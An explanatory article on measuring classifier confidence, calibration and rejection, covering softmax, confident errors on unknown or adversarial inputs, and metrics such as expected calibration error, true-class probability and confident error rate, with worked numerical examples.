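# Measuring whether a classifier's mistakes are confident, especially on inputs it should reject

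## Confidence, errors and inputs that should be rejected

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into animal species or handwritten marks into the digits 0 to 9. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and output a probability with each answer. That probability is the classifier's confidence. Given a picture of random pixels, a digit classifier may well answer "5" with a confidence above 90%. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a network on 10,000 such images. Its mistakes had an average confidence of 92.8%, and 45% of them were "5".

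If a picture contains no digit, any digit a classifier gives is wrong. The error rate counts that answer as one mistake, even if the classifier is confident. Choosing wrongly between 3 and 8 for a smudged digit also counts as one mistake, but if the classifier's confidence is low, someone has a reason to check the answer. Distinguishing these two kinds of mistake requires measurements other than the error rate, and careful decisions about which inputs the classifier should answer.

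### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one score for each class. These scores, the logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and the confidence is that largest value.

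Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and toads produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for toad, so the classifier predicts "cat" with confidence 0.67. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps their order but raises the confidence to 0.87. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many overconfident answers to the exponential's fast growth, which means small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal.

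Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, just as 2, 1 and 0 do. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so a photograph that fits all three classes badly can get the same probabilities as one that fits all three well. The confidence also can't drop below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, so with ten digits it is always at least 0.1.

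Whether this number should be called confidence is debatable. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It misread only 1.69% of the test images, but its average confidence on the misread images was 86%, which is a poor estimate of the probability of being right. Wrong answers still tended to have lower confidence than right ones, so the number helps to tell them apart. The text a language model produces can also include a confidence, in words or figures ("I am 80% sure"), and some researchers measure that instead.

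### Four kinds of test input

Training fixes the list of classes a classifier can predict. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the usual "closed set" assumption, under which a model trained on cats and dogs works as though no other classes existed. Real inputs can fall outside the list, so the right response to an input depends on how it relates to the listed classes.

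The simplest case is an input from a known class that the classifier gets wrong, such as a handwritten 4 with a closed top that the network reads as a 9. The right response is 4, but a low-confidence answer or a rejection does less harm than a confident 9. Because 4 is one of the possible outputs, one can also check how much probability it received. A 9 at 0.51 with the 4 at 0.47 is a near miss, while a 9 at 0.99 is a confident error.

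An altered input, or adversarial example, usually starts as an image that the classifier gets right. Somebody then deliberately changes it, often by amounts too small to see, until the classifier gets it wrong. An altered image of a 4, for example, still looks like a 4 to a person, so "4" is still the right answer. Rejecting the image avoids a wrong answer but also gives up the right one, which any person could give. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to recover the original class, while *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists altered inputs among those a classifier may reject as too unlike its training data.

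An unknown input belongs to none of the classes a classifier has learned. For a cat-and-dog classifier, an image of a fox is an unknown input, and so is random noise. Any class the classifier picks for such an input is wrong, so it should reject the input. If a softmax classifier cannot reject inputs, Goodfellow and colleagues would prefer that it spread its probabilities almost evenly over the classes.

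It is not always clear which inputs a classifier should reject. In *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, Grezes (2023) tested several digit networks on handwritten letters, and all of them classified the letter O as a 0 with high confidence, which is hard to count as an error. A dog of a breed missing from the training photographs is another kind of borderline case. Valdenegro-Toro counts it as outside the training distribution, but a cat-and-dog classifier can still correctly label it a dog.

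For language models, inputs that should be rejected also include multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is missing from the options. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane. The question is ordinary, but its true answer, Canberra, is not listed, so the right response is that no option is correct. A model that answers "Canberra" when the question comes without options may still pick Sydney when the instructions call for a letter, so a confident wrong choice doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the fact. As with the fox, nobody can look up the probability of the true answer among the options, because it isn't one of them.

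### Two ways to reject

The simpler way to reject is to set a threshold on a score. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the version that uses confidence, with a threshold t:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } \max_i p_i < t \\ \text{the predicted class} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The idea of rejecting low-confidence inputs goes back to C. K. Chow's work of 1957. Rejecting every input whose highest class probability falls below a suitable threshold is optimal when the probabilities are the true ones. A network's probabilities are only estimates, so the rule may not be optimal when applied to them.

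Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject an input. It may be ambiguous, lying where two classes overlap, or novel, lying far from anything in the training data. An ordinary classifier learns the boundaries between classes but not where its training data lie, so they argue that its confidence can justify rejecting ambiguous inputs but not novel ones. Rejecting novel inputs requires a different score, such as an estimate of how dense the training data are around the input.

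This is a little too strict as a description of practice. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their digit network typeface characters, its average confidence was 92%, but a randomly chosen real digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen character about 85% of the time. A threshold would reject many of the characters, but it would have to be very high.

The other way is to add a class that means "none of these" and reject an input when that class gets the largest probability. In the traditional form that Goodfellow and colleagues mention, the extra class has a constant logit. If that constant is 3 and the cat, dog and toad logits are 2, 1 and 0, the rejection class gets a probability of 0.64 and "cat" falls to 0.24. If the other logits are 12, 11 and 10 instead, the rejection class gets less than 0.0001. The constant makes the probabilities depend on the absolute size of the other logits,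 which has no effect in plain softmax.

Developers can also train an extra output on examples of inputs to reject. Valdenegro-Toro is sceptical of this because the examples can only sample an endless variety of unknown inputs, and a network that handles the sampled kinds very well is likely to fail on others. He recommends the method only where the unwanted inputs are well known in advance.

Rejection can go wrong by rejecting an input that the classifier would have got right, or by accepting one that it gets wrong. Rejecting more inputs lowers coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier answers. An unknown input has no right answer, so the only possible mistake is accepting it.

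An invented example by Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, shows how the two mistakes trade off. These are its nine predictions in order of confidence:

| Confidence | Predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | toad | dog |
| 0.85 | cat | cat |
| 0.83 | toad | toad |
| 0.78 | cat | cat |
| 0.70 | dog | dog |
| 0.64 | dog | dog |
| 0.63 | cat | toad |
| 0.58 | cat | cat |
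| 0.51 | dog | cat |

Without rejection, six of the nine answers are right. A threshold of 0.6 removes one right answer and one wrong one, leaving five right out of seven. A threshold of 0.7 leaves four right out of five. A threshold of 0.9 leaves only one answer, which is wrong.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Pavlovic compares this to a weather forecast, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A classifier is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Valdenegro-Toro considers overconfidence worse because it gives "a false sense of security".

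The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines for neural networks. One sorts the n predictions into bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

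B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and |B_m| is their number. With five bins, the predictions in the animal example fall into three. The bin from 0.8 to 1.0 has three predictions with an average confidence of 0.87. Two of them are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. The bin from 0.6 to 0.8 has four predictions with an average confidence of 0.69 and an accuracy of 0.75, so they are underconfident by 0.06. The two predictions with the lowest confidence are in a third bin, which has a gap of 0.045. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is 0.104.

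That figure depends heavily on how the predictions are binned. With ten bins, the same nine predictions give 0.18, or 0.24 if the prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above that boundary instead of the one below. Nine predictions are very few, but Pavlovic lists sensitivity to binning among the most frequent complaints about the measure on real data too.

A classifier with a low calibration error can still make many mistakes. If seven of ten pictures show cats, a classifier that answers "cat" to everything with confidence 0.7 has a calibration error of zero. But it cannot tell animals apart, and it assigns the same confidence to its three mistakes as to its seven correct answers.

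On a test set made up entirely of unknown inputs, accuracy is zero in every bin, so the calibration error is the average confidence. The highest softmax probability over K classes is at least 1/K, so a classifier that answers everything cannot be calibrated on such a set, however well it does on known inputs. Most published calibration figures come from known inputs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated. But good calibration under one set of conditions is weak evidence of good calibration under another. When Valdenegro-Toro reran a 2019 experiment, calibration error rose as he corrupted the test images more severely.

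### Why confident errors matter

In many proposed uses, a classifier settles the easy cases and passes the rest to a person, based on its confidence or a similar score. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the examples of a doubtful tumour scan sent to a radiologist and a borderline loan application sent to an analyst. The reviewer spends some time on low-confidence errors but never sees the high-confidence ones.

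Suppose two diagnostic classifiers each misdiagnose 50 of 1,000 scans, an error rate of 5%, and a hospital sends every scan with a confidence below 0.9 to a doctor. If 45 of the first classifier's errors have a confidence below 0.9, a doctor never reviews the other five. If only five of the second classifier's errors are below 0.9, 45 wrong diagnoses go unreviewed.

Low confidence tends to indicate an error, which is why it can be used to reject inputs, but errors come with low confidence much less reliably. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) tested a network on digits mixed with characters from other alphabets. An image with low confidence was probably an error, but an image that the network got wrong still had a good chance of high confidence.

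Recalibration will not necessarily help. Many methods adjust the confidence values after training so that they match accuracy better, but Rabanser points out that a correction that preserves the order of the values cannot repair a bad order. Scaling down all nine confidences in the animal example could make them fit the accuracy more closely, but the dog that the classifier took for a toad would still have the highest confidence. A reviewer who started with the least confident cases would still reach it last.

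## What each metric measures and how the metrics constrain one another

A hospital that sends low-confidence scans to a doctor needs to know how many wrong diagnoses have confidence above the cut-off. It has to read several metrics together, because neither the error rate nor the average confidence of the errors gives that number. The metrics all come from the same predictions, so the value of one often limits the values another can take.

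### Right, wrong and rejected

A classifier can do three things with an input: name the right class, name a wrong one, or reject it. Over n tested inputs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n}, \qquad \text{rejection rate} = \frac{n_{\text{rejected}}}{n}$$

and the three add up to 1. In the animal example, a threshold of 0.7 leaves four right answers, one wrong answer and four rejections, so the rates are 0.44, 0.11 and 0.44. Without the threshold the error rate was 0.33. The classifier got no better at telling animals apart; it answered fewer questions.

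Many papers divide the number of right answers by the number of accepted inputs instead of by all inputs, and call that accuracy too. The same five accepted answers then give an accuracy of 80%. A reader who subtracts this from 100% gets 20%, nearly twice the true error rate of 11%.

On unknown inputs accuracy is zero by definition, so the error rate and the rejection rate add up to 1. Papers on language models use other names for this error rate. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that chooses among listed options, calls it the "hard-answer rate" on unanswerable items. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right option in medical questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They call the share of questions on which a model picks that option its abstention rate, and the remaining share its hallucination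 rate.

Language models also produce outputs that are neither an answer nor a deliberate rejection. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) counts a response with no valid option as a failure to answer, which lowers accuracy, but not as an unsafe or overconfident answer. A model that often garbles its output would therefore look less accurate but safer, much as if it had rejected those questions.

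### Average confidence on right and wrong answers

With c_i for the confidence on input i, the two averages are

$$\bar c_{\text{right}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}} \sum_{i \text{ right}} c_i, \qquad \bar c_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{wrong}}} \sum_{i \text{ wrong}} c_i$$

Neither sum includes rejected inputs. If the classifier makes no errors, the second average is undefined, so reporting it as zero would be a mistake. In the animal example without rejection, the averages are 0.73 and 0.69, so confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

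In work on altered images, the mean confidence on errors is called the average confidence of adversarial class (ACAC). Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, define it over the altered images that a network gets wrong, and treat a low value as a sign of quality. They list it beside the misclassification ratio, the share of all altered images that the network gets wrong. ACAC should be read with that ratio because it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. It also depends on which attacks produced the images, and *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis* (2019) disputes the value of averaging over attacks at all.

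Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported mean confidence on errors for ordinary test images. The digit network had an error rate of 1.69% and a mean confidence on errors of 86%. The figures were 4.96% and 80% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 20.7% and 66% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The network with the lowest error rate was, on average, the most confident when it was wrong.

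The pattern does not always hold. Their classifier of film reviews as positive or negative had an error rate of 11.9% and a mean confidence on errors of 74%, while one that sorted newsgroup posts into 15 subjects had 7.31% and 53%. Part of the reason is that confidence can't be below 50% with two classes but can fall to 7% with 15. Comparing mean confidence on errors between classifiers with different numbers of classes is therefore risky.

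How high is too high? Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, give a useful yardstick: if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its mean confidence on errors can't exceed its accuracy. The reason is short. Among a calibrated classifier's answers with confidence c, a share 1 − c is wrong, so the average over errors gives each confidence the weight 1 − c. If all the confidences have mean μ, which under calibration is also the accuracy, and variance σ², then

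$$\bar c_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-c]} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

This is at most μ, and equals it only when every answer has the same confidence.

By this measure, Hendrycks and Gimpel's figures are less alarming than they look. The three image networks had accuracies of 98.3%, 95.0% and 79.3%, all well above their mean confidence on errors. A calibrated digit classifier with 98.3% accuracy could have a mean confidence of 86% on its errors. High mean confidence on errors is in itself evidence of miscalibration only if it exceeds the accuracy and there are enough errors for the mean to be reliable.

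### The probability left for the true class

When a classifier wrongly reads a 4 as a 9, it still gives the 4 some probability. Writing p_i(y_i) for the probability that input i's true class y_i received, the true-class probability on errors is

$$\bar p_{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{wrong}}} \sum_{i \text{ wrong}} p_i(y_i)$$

For altered images, the metric is published as average confidence of true class (ACTC), and Yang and colleagues count a high value as good. The name can be confusing because confidence usually refers to the class the classifier picked, which on an error is not the true class.

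Confidence puts a ceiling on this number. Take one error with confidence c. The predicted class has the largest probability, so the true class can't have more than c. All the probabilities add up to 1, so the true class can't have more than the 1 − c left over either. Hence

$$p(y) \le \min(c,\ 1-c)$$

If a classifier makes an error at confidence 0.97, it assigns the true class a probability of at most 0.03. This limit rises to 0.2 at confidence 0.8 and 0.5 at confidence 0.5. Below 0.5, the limit falls with the confidence because the true class can't be more probable than the predicted class. At confidence 0.3, for example, the limit is 0.3.

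The same limit applies to averages, so the mean confidence on errors and the mean true-class probability on errors add up to at most 1. If mean confidence is 0.97, the mean true-class probability lies between 0 and 0.03, and reporting it adds almost nothing. If mean confidence is 0.5, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. For example, two digit classifiers could both have a mean confidence on errors of 0.5. When one is wrong, it gives the right digit a probability of nearly 0.5, so its top two guesses nearly always include the right digit. When the other is wrong, it gives the right digit only 0.01 and spreads the remaining 0.49 over the other eight digits.

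With only two classes, a classifier that errs with confidence c always gives the true class a probability of exactly 1 − c, so the two averages carry the same information.

Yang and colleagues also use the margin between the probability of the wrongly predicted class and that of the runner-up, which they call noise tolerance estimation. When the true class is the runner-up, the margin equals the confidence minus the true-class probability. Otherwise it is smaller, because a third class has a higher probability than the true class.

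True-class probability can also be computed on right answers, where it equals the confidence. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) asked in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* how well it would separate right answers from wrong ones if it were known. If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the answer must be right, since no other class can have more. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer must be wrong, because the largest of K probabilities is never smaller than 1/K. In between, the answer can be right or wrong. For example, if "cat" is the true class and gets 0.40, the classifier is right when dog and toad get 0.35 and 0.25, and wrong when they get 0.45 and 0.15.

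Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, removed the ambiguous middle by first discarding every answer with a confidence of 1/2 or less. Their lemma is that among the remaining answers, the true-class probability is above 1/2 on every right one and below 1/2 on every wrong one. The proof takes two steps:

- On a right answer the predicted class is the true class. Its probability is the confidence, which is above 1/2.
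- On a wrong answer with confidence c, the true class gets at most 1 − c. Since c is above 1/2, this is below 1/2.

It makes no difference what caused the error. The lemma holds for altered images, blurred ones and ordinary ones alike.

The lemma can't detect errors by itself, because computing the true-class probability requires the label, and anyone who has the label can already see whether the answer is right. The true-class probability can instead serve as a training target. Corbière and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it from the first network's internal features. Pang and colleagues multiplied the confidence by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The ideal factor is the true-class probability divided by the confidence, which is 1 on right answers and less than 1 on wrong ones.

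Pang and colleagues prove that the separation holds even if the learned factor is somewhat inaccurate. If it is within ξ/2 of the ideal factor, for some ξ from 0 up to but not including 1, the corrected confidence still falls on the proper side of 1/2 for every answer whose original confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ). For example, a factor within 0.25 of the ideal suffices for answers with original confidence above 0.67. But an altered image that fools the classifier may also fool the learned factor, and the condition may then fail. Only experiments can show whether this happens, and Pang and colleagues ran those too.

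### Counting confident errors

The confident error rate at a level t is

$$\text{confident error rate} = \frac{\text{number of wrong, unrejected answers with } c_i \ge t}{n}$$

and the confident share of errors has the same numerator over n_wrong. Multiplying the share by the error rate gives back the rate. In the animal example at level 0.9, one of nine answers is a confident error, so the rate is 0.11 and the share is 0.33.

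Tahermazandarani and colleagues call this rate the unsafe confident error rate. Their formula counts every answer that differs from the correct one and is confident enough. On questions whose correct option they removed, the formula would count a confident and proper abstention as an unsafe error unless "insufficient information" is treated as the correct answer.

They also collected two kinds of confidence for each answer, a number the model generates as text and a probability computed from the logits of the option letters. These can differ, so the same set of answers can have a different confident error rate under each.

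Some confident errors may matter more to a clinician than others. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* counts only wrong answers that are both highly confident and clinically risky, which it calls dangerous overconfidence. This suits a medical test better than a plain count of confident errors. However, someone must label the wrong options by risk beforehand, and the result depends on those labels as well as on the classifier, which makes it harder to compare across tests.

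The mean confidence on errors limits the confident share, though only loosely. Call the mean m and the share s. Errors at or above level t have a confidence of at most 1, and the others are below t, so m is at most s + (1 − s)t. No confidence is below 1/K, so m is at least st + (1 − s)/K. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{m-t}{1-t} \ \le\ s\ \le\ \frac{m-1/K}{t-1/K}$$

A share can't go below 0 or above 1, so a bound outside that range has no effect. With ten classes and t = 0.9, a mean confidence of 0.95 implies a confident share of at least 50%, while a mean of 0.60 allows any share from 0% to 62.5%.

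For example, two digit classifiers, A and B, each see 1,000 unknown inputs, such as pictures of letters that resemble no digit. Each classifier uses a separate novelty score to reject some of them and assigns a digit to the rest.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 900 | 200 |
| Errors | 100 | 800 |
| Error rate | 10% | 80% |
| Mean confidence on errors | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Errors with confidence of 0.9 or more | 90 | 120 |
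| Confident error rate | 9% | 12% |
| Confident share of errors | 90% | 15% |

A looks far worse than B on mean confidence and on the confident share, but it makes an eighth as many errors and 30 fewer confident ones. A hospital would want A, and so would nearly anyone else affected by the mistakes. The error counts and mean confidences don't determine which classifier has the higher confident error rate, because they are consistent with anywhere from 50 to 100 confident errors for A and from 0 to 500 for B.

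The comparison still depends on the level. If all 90 of A's confident errors are at 0.99 and all 120 of B's are at 0.91, raising the level to 0.95 leaves A with 90 and B with none. Reporting the rate at two or three levels guards against this. If A also rejects nine out of ten known digits, it is of little use, but a test set containing only unknown inputs won't show this.

### How rejection raises the average

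A gap like the one between A and B can arise within a single classifier. Suppose it makes four errors, with confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.98, which average 0.745. The developers add a rule that rejects predictions with confidence below 0.7. This removes the errors at 0.5 and 0.6, which halves the number of errors but raises their average confidence to 0.94.

The threshold doesn't change the surviving errors, but it removes the least confident errors first, so the average confidence of the rest can only stay the same or rise, as long as any remain. The confident share at 0.9 rises from one half to 1. The upper bound on the true-class probability, averaged over the errors, falls from 0.255 to 0.06. Someone who looked only at ACAC and ACTC would conclude that the rule had done harm.

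The rule doesn't change the confident error rate at 0.9, which stays at two errors out of all tested inputs. This is correct, because the rule rejects only answers with confidence below 0.7. Dividing by accepted inputs instead would make the rate rise, because the rule leaves fewer of them.

A trained rejection class is less predictable because it needn't reject the least confident inputs first. If it rejected the errors at 0.9 and 0.98 and kept the others, the average would fall to 0.55. The error rate would be the same as under the threshold, but both dangerous errors would be gone. The average can therefore change after adding rejection because the remaining answers changed or because different errors remain, and the only way to tell which is to check the individual predictions.

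### Errors that a rejection class catches

A rejection rate of 8% sounds modest, but it leaves open whether the rejections fell on the right inputs. To find out, one needs a base classifier without the rejection class and a record of what both classifiers did with each input. The share of base errors caught is then

$$\text{caught share} = \frac{\text{inputs the base classifier got wrong and the new one rejects}}{\text{inputs the base classifier got wrong}}$$

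Suppose the two classifiers see the same 1,000 known inputs, with these invented results:

| | New: right | New: rejected | New: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: right | 850 | 35 | 15 | 900 |
| Base: wrong | 10 | 45 | 45 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 80 | 60 | 1,000 |

The new classifier rejects 8% of the inputs and catches 45% of the base classifier's errors. Of its 80 rejections, 35 are inputs that the base classifier had answered correctly. Training with the extra class also changed some of the other answers, correcting 10 errors and creating 15.

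The totals show none of this. With 100 base errors and 80 rejections, the number of errors caught could be anything from 0 to 80. The drop in error rate from 10% to 6% suggests that the rejection class dealt with 40 errors, but 40 is the number caught plus the number corrected, minus the number of new errors.

Pairing also makes statistical tests more sensitive. Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave every language model the same questions and compared accuracies with McNemar's test, which uses only the inputs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For the errors in the table above, the test would compare the 55 inputs on which only the base classifier errs with the 15 on which only the new one does. If the two classifiers were equally error-prone, we would expect those 70 inputs to split about evenly.

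When every input is unknown, the base classifier gets every input wrong, so the share of its mistakes that rejection catches equals the rejection rate. The distinction between these two metrics matters on known inputs and on test sets that mix known and unknown inputs.

### Measures for a classifier with a rejector

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, treat a simpler case, in which a separate rejector decides whether to keep the classifier's answer but never changes it. The pairing then comes for free, and each input falls into one of four groups: right and kept, wrong and kept, right and rejected, wrong and rejected. From these they build three measures:

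$$\text{nonrejected accuracy} = \frac{\text{right and kept}}{\text{all kept}}$$

$$\text{classification quality} = \frac{\text{right and kept} + \text{wrong and rejected}}{n}$$

$$\text{rejection quality} = \frac{\text{wrong and rejected} \,/\, \text{right and rejected}}{\text{all wrong} \,/\, \text{all right}}$$

Classification quality is the share of inputs for which the rejector keeps a right answer or discards a wrong one. Rejection quality is the odds of a wrong answer among the rejected inputs divided by the odds among all inputs, so a rejector that picks at random scores about 1.

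In their illustration, a classifier rejects 20% of its inputs and scores 62.5% for nonrejected accuracy, 65% for classification quality and 3.67 for rejection quality. These figures determine the size of all four groups. Out of 100 inputs, 50 are classified correctly and kept, 30 are misclassified and kept, 5 are classified correctly and rejected, and 15 are misclassified and rejected. The rejector catches 15 of the 45 errors. Without it, 55 answers would have been right, so rejection raises classification quality from 55% to 65%.

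Whether avoiding 15 errors is worth 20 rejections depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Condessa and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to each error and ρ to each rejection, with ρ between 0 and 1. The total loss is 45 if the classifier answers everything and 30 + 20ρ if it uses the rejector, so the rejector is better when ρ is below 0.75. This threshold equals the share of rejected inputs that the classifier got wrong, 15 out of 20. If two rejectors reject the same number of inputs, the one that keeps more right answers is better for every ρ.

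Each measure can make a poor rejector look good. A rejector that keeps a single right answer and rejects everything else has a nonrejected accuracy of 100%. One that rejects a single wrong answer and keeps the other 99 inputs, including errors, has an infinite rejection quality. Classification quality is harder to inflate, since it reaches 1 only when the rejector discards every error and no right answers. But it counts rejecting a right answer as equal to keeping a wrong one, which makes it unsuitable for most hospitals. Researchers often plot error against coverage for every threshold instead. This shows the whole trade-off, but someone must still choose a point on the curve.

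Confidence also has no effect on any of the three measures once the decision to keep or reject is made. If the classifier's confidence on the 30 errors that the rejector keeps rose from 0.6 to 0.99, none of the measures would change. They can therefore supplement the confident error rate but can't replace it.

### Unknown inputs and the missing true class

A cat-and-dog classifier has no correct class for a picture of a fox, so true-class probability on errors is undefined for that picture. If the classifier also has a rejection class, the fox's true class is "none of these", and the true-class probability is the probability assigned to that class. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) gives every unknown input the label c + 1, where c is the number of trained classes, and computes error and calibration error over all c + 1 classes. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*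 (2022) likewise adds a "none of the above" class during testing.

The same inequality applies here, so if the classifier calls the fox a dog with confidence 0.95, the rejection class got at most 0.05. If the confidence were 0.50, the rejection class could have got anything from 0 to almost 0.50. When the classifier fails to reject an unknown input, the true-class probability is therefore most informative if confidence in the wrong class is low. A low true-class probability in that case means the classifier divided most of the probability among known classes and gave little to rejection.

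If the rejection class counts as a true class, rejecting a known input, such as a cat, is an error because the input gets the wrong label. Under the three-way count, it is a rejection. In the paired example, counting rejections as errors would add the 35 right answers lost to rejection and the 45 errors caught to the 60 wrong answers, raising the error rate from 6% to 14%. Two papers' error rates are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same rule.

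The mean confidence on unknown inputs equals the calibration error when there is no rejection class. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) calls this metric mean maximum confidence (MMC) and reports it separately for unknown inputs, where lower is better, and for known inputs. If the classifier answers every input, MMC on unknown inputs is also the mean confidence on errors. MMC on known inputs averages over both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't isolate confidence on errors.

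When a test set mixes known and unknown inputs, the calibration error depends on the proportion of unknown inputs, which the tester chooses. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) follows an earlier proposal to include unknown inputs in the calibration error and count them all as wrong. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on known inputs and has an average confidence of 0.6 on unknown ones. Its expected calibration error is 0.30 if half of the test set is unknown, but 0.06 if a tenth is.

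*SanSi* avoids the problem by computing calibration error only on answerable items and using the hard-answer rate for unanswerable ones. This seems better than reporting a single calibration figure for a mixed set, which can improve because calibration improved on either group or because the set contained fewer unanswerable items. *SanSi* also measures how well confidence alone separates the two groups, as the probability that a random answerable item gets a higher confidence than a random unanswerable one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about missing evidence.

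### Calibration error and its direction

Calibration error also has a direction, which the usual summary discards. For a classifier that answers everything, the averages over right and wrong answers give the overall balance:

$$\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} = \text{error rate} \times \bar c_{\text{wrong}} \;-\; \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \bar c_{\text{right}})$$

Confidence in wrong answers adds to the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and doubt about right answers subtracts from it. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network gets 1.69% of its inputs wrong with an average confidence of 86%, which adds about 1.5 percentage points. If its average confidence on right answers were 98.5%, they would subtract about the same amount. A gap of zero is therefore compatible with quite confident errors, as long as the classifier is slightly underconfident on the many answers it gets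 right.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split the calibration error so that the two directions can't cancel. For two classes, let f be the predicted probability of the class the model favours and C the true frequency of that class among inputs with the same prediction. Then

$$\text{overconfidence} = \mathbb{E}[\max(f - C,\, 0)], \qquad \text{underconfidence} = \mathbb{E}[\max(C - f,\, 0)]$$

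and the two add up exactly to the average absolute gap between f and C. With more classes, the split applies to the predicted class against all the others.

The five bins of the animal example roughly separate overconfidence from underconfidence. The top and bottom bins are overconfident and contribute 0.077 of the calibration error of 0.104, and the middle bin is underconfident and contributes 0.028. The difference, 0.049, equals the mean confidence of 0.716 minus the accuracy of 0.667.

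When bins contain few predictions, chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets a positive calibration error. Berta and colleagues fit a correction to the confidences on one part of the data and measure how much it helps on another part. On average, this estimate can't overstate the error. They tested the method on real classifiers' predictions with simulated labels, so that they knew the true calibration error. For two classes, most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the trials, compared with 13% to 34% for variants of their method.

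Even a perfect estimate of overconfidence doesn't measure how many confident errors a classifier makes. A classifier that gives 1,000 answers at confidence 0.9 and gets 900 right has no overconfidence or underconfidence, but it makes 100 errors at confidence 0.9, a confident error rate of 10%.

The reverse case is more troubling, because a tiny calibration error can hide an answer that was wrong with near certainty. Take 1,000 answers, all at confidence 0.9999, of which one is wrong. The accuracy is 0.999, so the calibration error is 0.0009. Yet if the confidences were honest, one would expect an error about once in 10,000 answers. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that with at least one error in the data, confidences exist that keep the calibration error below 1/n while the evidence of overconfidence grows without limit. They propose a measure that reacts to such errors, the calibrated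 size ratio:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \text{ wrong}} \frac{1}{1 - c_i}$$

An error at confidence 0.5 adds 2 to the sum, one at 0.9 adds 10 and one at 0.9999 adds 10,000. Perfect calibration gives a ratio of 1. The example above gives 10, so a calibrated classifier would need ten times as many answers to make such an error by chance. Martin-Maroto and colleagues found that, on real data, recalibrating with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the confidences, left more evidence of overconfidence than not recalibrating. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, left less.

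The ratio for the nine animals is 1.92, and more than two thirds of it comes from the dog that the classifier labeled a toad. By Martin-Maroto and colleagues' formula for random variation, 1.92 is about 1.4 standard deviations above 1, so nine predictions are too few to show that the classifier is at fault. The ratio is also so sensitive to single errors that one wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1 makes it infinite, regardless of the other predictions.

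## Why a classifier can be certain about an input that fits no class

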